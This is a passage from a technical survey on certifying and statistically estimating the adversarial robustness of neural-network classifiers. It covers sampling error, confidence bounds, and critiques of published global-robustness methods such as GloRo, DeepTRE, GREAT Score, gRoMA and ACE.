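Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, also found errors in the published GloRo program. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which barely changed the classifier's outputs. The program then computed a constant that was far too small and reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were correctly labelled and robust at a radius of 1.58. But attacks found adversarial examples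 within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

Their replacement uses a method that approaches the norm from above, and a proof checker confirmed that its code computes valid bounds. On a network trained for a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the digits, compared with 95.76% for the original program, and attacks showed that the true share of robust digits was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Once the constants are known, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size. Like many verifiers, the replacement does not account for rounding inside the network itself.

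### Using a confidence-based proof at run time

A confidence-based global proof can also certify inputs that arrive after the verifier has run. Suppose the proof establishes the asymmetric rule at radius ε and threshold τ. For each new input, the system runs the network and checks whether the highest softmax value exceeds τ. If it does, the network assigns the same label to every input in the domain within ε of the new one, and certifying this takes no further computation.

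Several proofs for one network can be combined. For the activity network in the previous section, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric rule at a radius of 0.001 for a threshold of 60%, and at 0.01 for 99%. A sensor reading with a softmax value of 97% therefore has a certified radius of 0.001, and one with 99.5% has a certified radius of 0.01. A reading below 60% has no certificate, although it may well be robust. The proofs also don't apply to readings outside the verified domain, or to the network once it has been retrained.

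The alternative is to verify every input as it arrives. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, using a digit network with about 100 units. Each complete check took 11 seconds on average, and finding the safe radius took eight or nine checks, so each digit took around a minute and a half. An incomplete verifier needed less than a second per check. Verifying each input also provides a radius for low-confidence inputs, and the radius can help identify errors. On a larger digit network, rejecting inputs with a proved radius below 0.01 removed 75% of the misclassified digits in the sample and only 3% of the correctly classified ones.

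The symmetric rule guarantees less at a single input, because it allows a confident answer to change to another label if the new answer is not confident. On the interval, the rule at a radius of 0.01 covers margins above 0.01, so the input 0.506, with a margin of 0.012, counts as confident. But a perturbation can move it to 0.496, where the label is A, and uniform noise changes its label 20% of the time.

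A symmetric proof is therefore useful mainly when the system discards low-confidence answers, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* describes as a common way to limit risk. A small perturbation can then turn an accepted answer into a rejection, but never into a different accepted answer. The proof does not show how often perturbations cause rejections, and frequent rejections may themselves be a safety problem.

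The asymmetric rule at radius ε also implies the symmetric rule at 2ε, by an argument that Leino and colleagues use for GloRo. If two confident inputs are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both. The midpoint must then have the same label as each input, so the two inputs have the same label.

### What an average leaves open

Because the overall failure probability λ is an average of p(x), a small λ guarantees nothing at any particular input, but it does limit how many inputs can have a large p(x). If a share s of inputs have a p(x) of at least κ, they alone contribute at least s·κ to the average. Since no other input contributes a negative amount, s·κ is at most λ, and therefore

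s ≤ λ/κ.

This is Markov's inequality. For λ = 0.001, it gives the following limits.

| Chance of failure at an input, κ | Largest possible share of such inputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

Up to 1% of inputs may thus fail a tenth of the time. The share reaches this limit if those inputs have a p(x) of exactly 10% and all the others never fail, but it is usually smaller. On the interval, where λ is 0.5%, the limit for κ = 10% is 5% of inputs, while the actual share is 1.6%.

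The last row has a further consequence. Every input could have a p(x) of 0.1%, in which case all of them have adversarial examples and the worst-case robust share is zero. (Limits in the other direction, from a robust share to λ, come up in a later section.)

The 1% applies to an input drawn at random, before we know anything about it. Suppose an image shows a foggy road at night, and such images make up a share w of the distribution. Their average p(x) can be as high as λ/w. With λ = 0.001, that is 2% for w = 5% and 100% for w = 0.1%. In the second case, every image of this kind could fail every time. An operator who needs to know p(x) for one such image has to test that image directly. For example, 29 random perturbations without a failure give 95% confidence that its p(x) is below 10%.

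In practice λ is also an estimate. If sampling has shown with 95% confidence that λ is at most 1%, we can conclude with the same confidence that at most 10% of inputs have a p(x) of 10% or more. The confidence stays at 95% because this step involves no further sampling.

### A Lipschitz limit for most close pairs

Mangal and colleagues proposed a compromise between a Lipschitz constant and an average in 2019. It is called probabilistic Lipschitzness, and Zhao gives the definition. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the input distribution and consider only pairs that lie within ε of each other. The model has the property if, with probability at least 1 − η,

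distance between their scores ≤ k·(distance between x and x′).

The constant k can be much smaller than one that holds everywhere, because a small share η of close pairs may exceed the limit. The margin calculation still applies to pairs within the limit. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the scores of such a pair differ by at most 1. For an input with a margin of 2, the scores must change by at least 1.41 for the label to change, so the input has the same label as every partner within the limit.

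This doesn't give the input a safe radius, because some of its close partners may be among the exceptions. Markov's inequality again bounds how concentrated the exceptions can be. If η is 0.001, at most 1% of close pairs have a first input that breaks the limit with a tenth or more of its partners. But this percentage weights inputs by how often they appear in close pairs, so an unusual input with few close partners could break the limit with all of them and hardly affect the percentage.

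The partner x′ is also a naturally occurring input rather than an arbitrary point in the ball, so the property may not cover an attacker's perturbation at all. Close natural pairs are rare, since two photographs drawn independently are almost never within a small radius of each other. Mangal and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws the relevant pairs more often and corrects for this with weights, together with an analysis that bounds the network's outputs over whole sets of inputs.

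## How do local results at sampled inputs give a global estimate with stated confidence?

The overall failure probability λ is the average of p(x) over the input distribution, so we can estimate it by drawing inputs at random, estimating p(x) at each with any single-input method, and averaging the results. This estimate has two sources of error, because we test only some inputs and only some perturbations of each. Testing more perturbations reduces only the error in each estimate of p(x), so λ can remain very uncertain even when the local estimates are precise.

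### Two stages of sampling

Suppose we draw N inputs independently from the input distribution and perturb each one M times. If the model fails on k of the M perturbations of an input x, k/M estimates p(x), and the average of these fractions over the N inputs estimates λ. By the law of total expectation, the estimate of λ is correct on average for any N and M, because the mean of k/M at a given input x is p(x), and the mean of p(x) over the input distribution is λ.

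To find the typical error, start with one input. At a fixed x, the fraction k/M varies around p(x) with variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/M. The input is itself random, and p(x) varies around λ with a variance that we write as Var(p). The law of total variance lets us add the two, and averaging N independent fractions divides the sum by N. Writing E[…] for an average over the input distribution, we get

variance of the estimate = Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(NM).

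The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and λ. Since M appears only in the term with p(1 − p), the standard error can't fall below √(Var(p)/N), however many perturbations we use.

The formula also applies to tests of language models, with questions in place of inputs and repeated answers in place of perturbations. Miller (2024) derives it for this case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the formula's two parts data variance and prediction variance.

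### Many inputs or many perturbations

Suppose 1% of inputs are fragile, with p(x) = 0.5, and the others never fail. Then λ = 0.005, Var(p) = 0.002475 and E[p(1 − p)] = 0.0025. The table shows four ways to spend 100,000 model runs. (It leaves out the one run at each centre that provides the reference label.)

| Inputs, N | Perturbations of each, M | Standard error | Chance of drawing no fragile input |
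|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0050 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0016 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0005 | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.0002 | practically zero |

With 100 inputs, the standard error is as large as λ. The estimate is zero in 37% of runs, about 0.5% in another 37%, and about 1% or more in the rest. The 1,000 perturbations at each sampled input give a very good estimate of p(x), but the estimate of λ depends almost entirely on how many fragile inputs are in the sample.

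For a fixed number of runs, testing one perturbation per input (M = 1) is always at least as good as testing more. If every input has the same p(x), Var(p) is zero and only the total number of runs matters. If p(x) is 0 or 1 at every input, one perturbation is enough to determine p(x), and further perturbations of the same input add no information.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth also found that a single perturbation per input is often enough. They explain that a small group of fragile inputs usually dominates the average, so a large relative error at a very robust input hardly matters, and that errors at individual inputs cancel when the dataset is large. The rare-event methods for single inputs are therefore seldom worth the extra computation here, because whether p(x) is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹² at some input makes no visible difference to a λ of 0.5%.

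Their networks for small photographs were close to the extreme case where p(x) is always 0 or 1. More than 80% of the images kept the correct label under practically all noise. For a network trained on adversarial examples, nearly all the other images were misclassified practically every time, so a second perturbation of the same image would have added very little information.

### When a fresh input is expensive

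A new input can cost much more than a model run, for example if a specialist has to label a medical scan. Let c be the cost of a fresh input, measured in model runs. A budget of B runs then pays for N = B/(c + M) inputs, and the variance becomes

(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/M) · (c + M)/B.

When we multiply this out, M appears in two places: M·Var(p), which grows with M, and c·E[p(1 − p)]/M, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

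M = √(c · E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)).

In the example, the ratio under the root is about 1, so if each input takes the same resources as 100 runs, the best M is 10 perturbations per input. A budget of 100,000 runs then allows 909 inputs and gives a standard error of 0.0017. With the same budget, using 5 or 20 perturbations per input raises the standard error by only about 2%, while using 1 or 100 raises it to 0.0022 and using 1,000 raises it to 0.0052.

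Testers don't know the two variances in advance, but they can estimate them from a small trial run by perturbing each input twice and counting how often exactly one of the two perturbations fails. This happens with probability 2·E[p(1 − p)], so half the observed fraction estimates E[p(1 − p)]. The two variances add up to λ(1 − λ), so subtracting that estimate from the trial's estimate of λ(1 − λ) gives an estimate of Var(p).

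For small datasets, Wang, Webb and Rainforth tried adaptive stratified sampling, which uses more perturbations on the inputs whose results vary most. The estimate varied somewhat less than when every input got the same number of perturbations, but there was no noticeable advantage on larger datasets. The method makes the average over the sampled inputs more precise, but if those are 100 images from a large distribution, the choice of images still contributes Var(p)/100 to the variance of the estimate of λ.

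### Treating all the runs as independent

A common mistake is to pool all N·M results as if each came from a fresh input. With 100 inputs and 1,000 perturbations of each, the pooled calculation gives a standard error of about 0.0002 if the estimate comes out near 0.5%. The true standard error is 22 times as large. Pooling understates the variance by a factor of

1 + (M − 1) · Var(p)/(λ(1 − λ)),

which is about 498 here. The 100,000 runs contain about as much information about λ as 201 independent ones.

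The mistake is worst when the sample has no fragile inputs, which happens in 37% of runs. All 100,000 perturbations then keep their label, and the pooled Clopper–Pearson upper bound on λ is 0.003% at 95% confidence. The true value is 167 times as large. The stated confidence accounts for the choice of perturbations but not the choice of inputs.

Miller's remedy is to average the results at each input and calculate the standard error from the N averages. Inputs that come in groups, such as frames from one drive, need the same treatment because they are not independent draws from all road scenes. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when grouping them by passage.

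Calculating the standard error from the averages still fails if the sample has no fragile inputs, because the averages are then all zero and so is the standard error. A method with a guaranteed confidence level has to allow for fragile inputs that the sample missed.

### Exact bounds on λ

Such a guarantee is simple when M = 1. Each draw consists of a fresh input and one random perturbation of it, so the draws are independent and each fails with probability λ. The number of failures therefore follows a binomial distribution, however much p(x) varies between inputs, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to λ as it did to p(x) at a single input. For example, 500 failures in 100,000 draws give 95% confidence that λ is at most 0.54%. The 299-draw example at the start also used M = 1.

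When each input has more than one perturbation (M > 1), the total number of failures no longer follows a binomial distribution. Using only the first perturbation of each input keeps the exact bound. Alternatively, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the N per-input averages adds √(ln 20/(2N)) to the estimate at 95% confidence.

Discarding data sounds wasteful, but it is often better when failures are rare. Take 10,000 inputs with 10 perturbations each and an average failure rate of 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.7%. If 50 of the 10,000 first perturbations failed, the exact bound from those alone would be 0.63%. (The choice of which perturbation to keep mustn't depend on the results.)

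Without further assumptions, a small number of sampled inputs limits how tight a bound on λ any method can give. Suppose a verifier proves that p(x) is zero at all 100 sampled inputs. If 2.9% of all inputs always failed, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 5.3% of the time. A method that reported a bound below 2.9% after such a sample would therefore be wrong too often to have 95% confidence. Testing a single perturbation at each of 100 inputs and finding no failures supports the same bound as the 100 proofs, about 3%.

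The proofs for the same 100 inputs let us conclude that at least 97% of inputs are worst-case robust, whereas testing perturbations can't rule out an adversarial example around any input.

### An interval for the robust share

There are two sources of doubt about the robust share q: the inputs that the verifier leaves undecided and the limited sample. Suppose that of 1,000 sampled inputs, 620 are proved robust, 300 are broken and 80 are undecided. We obtain a 95% interval for q as follows:

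1. The share of all inputs that the verifier would prove robust can't be larger than q. From 620 in 1,000, the Clopper–Pearson method gives 97.5% confidence that this share is at least 0.589.
2. Every robust input is either proved or undecided, so q can't be larger than the share of inputs that the verifier would fail to break. From 700 in 1,000, we have 97.5% confidence that this share is at most 0.728.
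3. Each statement is false in at most 2.5% of samples, so both are true in at least 95%. In those samples, q lies between 0.589 and 0.728.

The resulting interval is about 0.59 to 0.73. Undecided inputs account for 0.08 of its width, and sampling accounts for the other 0.06. Ten times as many inputs, with the same proportions, would narrow the interval only to 0.61 to 0.71, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the fraction of undecided inputs. Beyond that point, giving the verifier a longer time limit would narrow the interval more than adding inputs.

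Leaving out the undecided inputs would give 620 out of 920, or 0.67, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.70. This assumes that undecided inputs are robust as often as decided ones, which there is no good reason to expect. If none of the 80 undecided inputs is robust, the estimate of q from the sample is 0.62, which lies outside the interval.

The same steps apply to the two photograph networks whose verification results overlapped in the section on local proofs. Treating their 10,000 test images as a random sample widens the first network's range from 66.0–72.6% to about 65–73%, and the second's from 60.3–74.6% to about 59–75%. With that many images, sampling adds only about one percentage point at each end. We still can't tell which network is more robust because of the undecided images.

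Testers who don't have a strong verifier can instead use counts from an attack and a weaker proof method. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that the gap between the two is often large, and that models rarely improve on both at once. The attack alone gives an upper limit that depends on the attack used, so ranking models by it may not match their ranking by true robustness. If an attack fails on 700 of 1,000 inputs, a confidence interval around 70% accounts for the sampling of inputs, but it describes the attack's failure rate, not q.

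### A share that counts tolerable failures

Estimating the softer robust share, which counts an input as robust if p(x) is at most κ, needs a larger M than estimating λ because we use each local estimate to make a yes-or-no decision. Errors in these decisions may not cancel when we average over inputs.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, draws 100 perturbations of each test image. One of its measures is the share of images whose failure probability p(x) is at most 1%, estimated as the share with at most one failure in 100. An image with a p(x) of 2% passes this test 40% of the time, and an image with a p(x) of 0.5% fails it 9% of the time. Adding more images would make the estimate of the pass rate more precise, but the pass rate would still differ from the share of images with a p(x) of at most 1%.

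The benchmark's 100 perturbations per image are more than are necessary to estimate the average failure probability. Its adversarially trained ResNet-18 labels about 8,400 test images correctly and fails on 0.37% of random perturbations of them at a radius of 0.03. One perturbation per image would have given a standard error of at most 0.07 percentage points.

When κ is very small, even a few thousand perturbations may not include a failure. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes this problem with the plain two-stage method and turns to multilevel splitting and extrapolation at each input. These methods introduce their own local errors, which the next section discusses.

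Mu and Lim object more fundamentally to this kind of share because it leads to statements about the probability that a probability exceeds a tolerance, with a further error probability for the test at each input. Each level adds a number that someone has to choose and justify. λ avoids this because it has no tolerance and, with M = 1, needs only one confidence level. But as the previous section showed, λ doesn't measure how the failures are spread over the inputs, so the choice between λ and the share depends on whether that spread matters in the application.

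### When error probabilities add up

A certificate from randomised smoothing may be false with a small probability α, which the tester chooses (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the usual settings are α = 0.001 and 100,000 noisy copies per input.

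Suppose we certify 1,000 inputs this way and want to claim that all the certificates are true. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false certificate is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. That sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. If each certificate independently had exactly a 0.1% chance of being false, all 1,000 would be true in only 37% of runs.

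To claim with 95% confidence that all 1,000 certificates are true, we can use the union bound and set α to 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 for each input. The number of noisy copies needed per input grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If every copy gets the same label, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.00005 requires 43% more copies to certify the same radius. If we instead keep the number of copies at 100,000, with σ = 0.5, the certified radius shrinks from 1.91 to 1.86. The union bound doesn't assume independence, so it also holds if the tests reuse the same random noise.

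A claim about the share of robust inputs doesn't need this correction. At a given radius, the probability that a random input receives a certificate is at most q + α, where q is now the smoothed classifier's robust share. If 620 of 1,000 inputs receive one, we have 95% confidence that this probability is at least 0.594, so with α = 0.001, q is at least 0.593. Allowing for false certificates lowers the bound by 0.001, however many inputs are tested. On average, up to one in a thousand tests may produce a false certificate, which hardly changes the share but may matter a great deal to someone relying on that certificate.

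The method can also fail to certify a robust input. This makes the lower limit on q conservative but still valid. An input without a certificate can't be counted as non-robust, so smoothing alone gives no upper limit on q.

Bounding p(x) at every sampled input and then combining the bounds gives a valid upper bound on λ, but a much looser one than necessary, because bounding an average does not require a separate bound for each input. Suppose 1,000 inputs are tested with 100 perturbations each, no failures occur, and each stage is allowed a 2.5% chance of error. The union bound leaves an error probability of 0.000025 for each input, which gives an upper bound of 10.0% on every p(x). Hoeffding's inequality adds 4.3 percentage points for the sampling of inputs, so λ is at most 14.3% with 95% confidence. Using only the first perturbation of each input gives an upper bound of 0.3% at the same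 confidence.

### From training images to test images

All these bounds assume that the sampled inputs are independent of the network. Training images are not, because the network has been adjusted to fit them. Wang, Webb and Rainforth measured the effect of using training images from the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their network-wide measure uses the true label as the reference label. They trained large residual networks in four ways and tested each on the training images and on images not used in training. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly, averaged over five runs, under uniform noise and under a PGD attack, both at a radius they give as roughly 8 brightness levels out of 255.

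| Training method | Noise, training images | Noise, test images | Attack, training images | Attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same noise | 98.1% | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise about three times as large | 94.1% | 88.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 96.3% | 88.1% | 67.3% | 40.1% |

Robustness to noise carries over to test images much better than robustness to attacks. Between training and test images, the network trained on adversarial examples loses 8.2 points under noise and 27.2 under attack. Even the smaller gap is too large to ignore in a safety claim. The network trained on the same noise has a failure rate of 1.9% on the training images and 7.6% on the test images. If a single network failed on 760 of 10,000 test images, each perturbed once, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 8.1%.

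The newer results from Zhang and colleagues show a similar pattern. For a ResNet-18 on the same photographs, the gap under noise is 4.8 points after training with noise and 11.4 points after training on adversarial examples. The second network's gap under attack is 25.0 points. (These gaps probably count images that the network mislabels without noise as failures. The network scores 99.6% on test images that it labels correctly, and adding 11.4 points to that would exceed 100%.)

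The two studies report different results on which training method protects better against noise. In Wang, Webb and Rainforth's results, shown in the table above, training with noise is ahead by about four points. Zhang and colleagues find that training on adversarial examples is better at a radius of 0.03, with 99.6% against 99.1%, but they count only images that the network labels correctly without noise. This favours adversarial training, which left the network with only 83.8% of the original images correct, compared with 94.2% for noise training. Multiplying the two figures for each network gives about 84% of all images for adversarial training and 93% for noise training, which agrees with Wang, Webb and Rainforth's order. At a radius of 0.12, the same calculation gives 80% for adversarial training and 66% for noise training, so adversarial training is better there by either measure.

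Wang, Webb and Rainforth also prove an upper limit on the gap that holds even for the network's own training data. The limit applies to a smooth loss function, not directly to a count of failures. One part of it measures how flexible the class of networks is and grows only with the logarithm of the widest layer's size. For worst-case robustness, an earlier result shows that the corresponding quantity grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of values in each input, which suggests a larger gap but doesn't prove one.

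The other part of the limit is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) for a loss between 0 and 1, where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, it is 1.8 percentage points. It shrinks as the number of images N grows, but it doesn't depend on M, the number of perturbations per image, because perturbations of the same image depend on each other and the proof has to treat them as one block. For 10,000 fresh test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points and needs no extra term for the network's flexibility.

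## What do the published methods for combining local results guarantee?

Six published methods turn results at single inputs into a figure for a whole model. Three use safe radii, one averages probabilities within a class, and two use the share of inputs that are robust enough. Most give some guarantee, but it often covers only part of the error. For example, a method may prove every local result but ignore the error from the choice of inputs, or account for that error but rely on local results that could be wrong.

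### The average safe radius

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define global robustness as the average safe radius over a set of test images. They measure distance by the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes, and consider this a good stand-in for attacks such as a sticker on a street sign. A safe radius of 2 means that no change to two pixels can alter the label, but some change to three can.

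Their program, DeepTRE, starts with t = 1 and treats each image as follows:

1. For every set of t pixels, it tries a grid of values and records the largest fall in the score of the image's label.
2. If the most damaging change leaves the label the same, the lower bound on the safe radius rises to t. If not, the safe radius is t − 1 and the image is finished.
3. It applies the most damaging changes together, one after another, until the label changes, and then undoes those it didn't need. The safe radius must be smaller than the number of pixels still changed.
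4. It increases t by one and repeats.

A user can stop at any point and average the bounds reached so far. For 5,300 handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds was 1.97 after the first round, and the final average was 2.1. Later rounds take much more computation, because an image of this size has 196 single pixels but 19,110 pairs and about 1.2 million triples.

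The lower bounds are proofs only if the grid is fine enough that the label can't change between grid points, which Ruan and colleagues establish from the network's Lipschitz constant. Step 2 also seems able to miss a change of label because, as they describe it, the program checks the label only where the original label's score is lowest. With three labels, the original listed first, the scores there might be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the label stays the same. At another point they might be 0.45, 0.55 and 0, so the label changes. Minimising the original label's margin over the highest other score, instead of its score alone, would fix this.

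Even exact radii would give the average for only those 5,300 images, and Ruan and colleagues don't estimate how far it might be from the average over all digits. If we treat the images as a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.3 pixels at 95% confidence, which is more than the average itself. The margin is this wide because a radius could in principle be anything up to 196. Counting every radius above 5 as 5 before averaging shrinks the margin to 0.08 pixels. This can't raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is still valid for the true one.

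### The whole distribution of safe radii

An average radius of 2 could mean that every image has a radius of 2, or that half have a radius of 4 and the rest have a radius of 0. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore keep the radius of each image and study how the radii are distributed. The resulting curve gives the share of images that are robust in the worst case at every radius, rather than only at one radius chosen in advance.

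To find an image's radius, measured as the largest change to any pixel, they run a complete verifier inside a binary search over 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399. The search tests two values at once. If the verifier proves robustness at the larger value or finds an adversarial example at the smaller one, the other query is unnecessary. On small digit networks, each image took an average of about 12 queries and just under two hours.

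The curves can cross. On training images, one digit network was robust on 100% of images at a radius of 0.012 and another on 93%, but at 0.04 the figures were 49% and 66%. A test at either radius alone would have given a misleading ranking. (These shares leave out images that the network mislabels. The least accurate of the 12 networks labels only 76% of test images correctly, so its curve describes about three quarters of them.)

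We can attach a confidence level to such a curve without assuming anything about its shape. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a curve measured on N random inputs lies, with 95% confidence, within

√(ln 40 / 2N)

of the true curve at every radius simultaneously. That is about 14 percentage points for 100 images and 1.4 for 10,000. When a time-out prevents the verifier from finding the exact radius, Bosman and colleagues record the largest proved one, so the lower edge of this band remains a valid bound on the robust share.

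Bosman and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution to the radii, which assumes that the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. With about 100 images per network, a standard statistical test didn't reject this shape for 11 of the 12 networks. They conclude that it should be possible to determine a network's robustness without testing many inputs. But a test on 100 images rejects a given curve only if it is off by about 14 percentage points somewhere. With 400 images on each of five networks, the test did reject the log-normal shape. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to the test being too strict with large samples. The more natural explanation is that the larger sample revealed an existing misfit, although rounding the radii to steps of 0.002 may have contributed. The fit matters most for very small radii, where a sample of 100 has the fewest images to check it against.

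The same caution applies to their finding that radii don't differ significantly between training and test images. With 100 images of each kind, the statistical test would detect only a difference of about 19 points or more. The previous section described a network trained on adversarial examples whose accuracy under attack was 27 points lower on test images than on training images.

The verifier is the main problem for larger networks. On two adversarially trained networks for small photographs, it resolved none of the queries for 51% and 62% of the images, and Bosman and colleagues excluded these networks from further analysis.

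### A radius from the margin alone

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, avoid the verifier altogether. They draw images of known classes from a generative model, which produces new images resembling those it was trained on, and run the classifier once on each. If the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, the local score of an image is

√(π/2) · (score of the true label − highest other score),

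or zero if the classifier is wrong. The factor √(π/2) is about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average over the generated images, usually 500 of them. Li, Chen and Ho present each local score as a straight-line distance within which no adversarial example exists, and the average as a certified lower bound on the average safe radius.

This can't be true for every classifier, because the formula doesn't limit how steeply the scores change. For example, if the classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a score of 1 to the label it chooses and 0 to the other, every margin is 1, so the GREAT Score is 1.25. But the average safe radius is 0.25, and any two inputs are at most 1 apart.

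As an earlier section showed, a margin m guarantees a radius of m/(√2·K), where K is the Lipschitz constant. This radius is as large as the local score only if K is at most 1/√π, or about 0.56. GREAT Score uses only the model's outputs, so it is fast and outsiders can apply it to commercial face-recognition services, but K can't be determined from those outputs. Without a separate bound on K, the score indicates robustness but doesn't certify it.

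In the experiments, 17 classifiers of small photographs scored between 0.11 and 0.58. For each classifier, the average distance at which an attack succeeded was larger than its score, ranging from 1.08 to 1.94. This is consistent with the scores being valid lower bounds but doesn't prove that they are. Li, Chen and Ho also "calibrate" the score by rescaling the classifier's outputs. This raised one model's score from 0.12 to 1.12, although rescaling changes no labels and therefore no safe radius. Calibration improved the rank correlation with an established attack-based ranking from 0.66 to 0.90, but it requires attacks on the generated images, which the basic method was designed to avoid.

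The published guarantee for the sampling error is very loose. It requires 32e·ln(2/δ)/ε² images to keep the error within ε with confidence 1 − δ. With 500 images and 95% confidence, ε is 0.80, which is larger than any of the 17 uncalibrated scores. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to a quantity between 0 and 1.25 gives a margin of 0.076 with the same number of images and confidence level, so 500 images are enough for a rough comparison.

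Both margins apply to generated images. Under a strong attack, all 17 classifiers were 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate on these images than on real test images. Drawing more generated images would not correct this difference.

### Averaging probabilities within a class

gRoMA, by Levy and colleagues, averages probabilities. It takes images of one class, skips those that the network mislabels, runs RoMA (the method that fits a normal curve to the scores) on each of the others, and averages the results. Its local quantity is the probability that a perturbation of up to 0.04 per pixel changes the score for that class by less than 0.07. (RoMA follows the highest wrong score instead, so gRoMA computes something slightly different from what it defines.)

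Levy and colleagues tested a network of about 800,000 parameters that classifies small photographs, using 100 images per class. The class averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and each class took less than 21 minutes. For the airplane class they concentrated on the Airbus A320-200, so the 99.91% average may not hold for airplanes in general.

They state an error margin of 5 percentage points. The probability of exceeding it, they calculate, is below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for five other classes. These figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent values misses its true mean by e or more with a probability of at most

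2·exp(−2ne²/w²).

Here w is the width of a range that must contain every value. The local results are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1, and w = 1. With n = 100 and e = 0.05, the bound is 1.21, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For 95% confidence in the same margin, the inequality requires 738 images.

The small published probabilities depend on a smaller w. Levy and colleagues set w to ten standard deviations, five on either side of the mean, arguing that nearly all values of a normal distribution fall within this range. For ships, a probability of 0.16% corresponds to a w of about 0.26, and so to a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. But a normal distribution with this standard deviation and a mean of 99.52% would put over 40% of its values above 100%, which is impossible for a probability, so the local results must be strongly skewed.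 For example, the mean and standard deviation would be about right if three ships in a hundred had a local result of 85% and the rest had 100%.

A sample of 100 can't support the published error probability of 0.0005% without further assumptions. Suppose that just over 5% of the images in a class had a result of 0% and the rest had 100%. In 0.6% of runs, a sample of 100 would contain none of the images with a result of 0%, and gRoMA's average would be wrong by more than 5 points. That is over a thousand times the published probability.

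The classes differ by at most 0.4 points, so a margin of 5 points doesn't support the conclusion that they differ significantly. The margin isn't unreasonable in itself. If we perturbed each of 100 random images once and at most one failed, the Clopper–Pearson method would give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 4.7%.

### The robust share at every tolerance

Li, Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of inputs whose local failure probability p(x) is at most a tolerance κ, for every κ at once. They call this curve the cumulative robustness function, R(κ). It resembles the curve of Bosman and colleagues, but the radius is fixed and the tolerance varies. Since multilevel splitting at every input would take too long, their algorithm, ACE, uses it on only some of them:

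1. It draws N inputs from a generator and perturbs each about 200 times.
2. For each input, it records the mean and standard deviation of the margin. If the margins followed a normal distribution, these two numbers would determine p(x).
3. It runs splitting on a smaller set of the inputs to get better estimates of p(x).
4. It fits a straight line that relates the logarithms of the two estimates, and uses the line to correct the estimates for all the other inputs.
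5. It averages, over all N inputs, the estimated chance that p(x) is at most κ.

The experiment used a generator of handwritten characters in 50 classes. The table compares ACE with splitting alone. The ± values are standard deviations over 30 runs, each of which took about two hours.

| Method | Inputs | Inputs with splitting | R(10⁻⁵) | R(10⁻¹⁰) | R(10⁻¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting only | 70 | 70 | 94.9 ± 2.7% | 87.6 ± 3.5% | 76.4 ± 4.7% |
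| ACE | 800 | 60 | 95.0 ± 0.4% | 86.4 ± 0.9% | 73.5 ± 2.8% |

Li, Zhao and colleagues treat the smaller spread as a sign of greater accuracy, arguing that all the methods are correct on average. They don't prove this for ACE. At 10⁻¹⁵ the two averages differ by 2.9 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so at least one method must be biased there.

ACE's spread at 10⁻⁵ is even smaller than the 0.77 points expected from counting 800 independent inputs exactly. This is probably because ACE gives each input a probability of passing instead of a yes or no, which reduces the randomness. But the fitted line can still be wrong in the same way in every run.

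The line has to be extrapolated a long way. If the margins are normally distributed, a p(x) of 10⁻¹⁵ means failures begin about eight standard deviations from the mean margin. A 5% error in the standard deviation, typical for 200 perturbations, changes the estimate of p(x) by a factor of 20 or more.

Li, Zhao and colleagues offer a formal guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, the estimated share of inputs that pass lies within a chosen distance of the true share. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality if we count inputs and know whether each one passes. They don't extend the guarantee to ACE, which also has to estimate whether each input passes.

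### From a robust share to a failure probability

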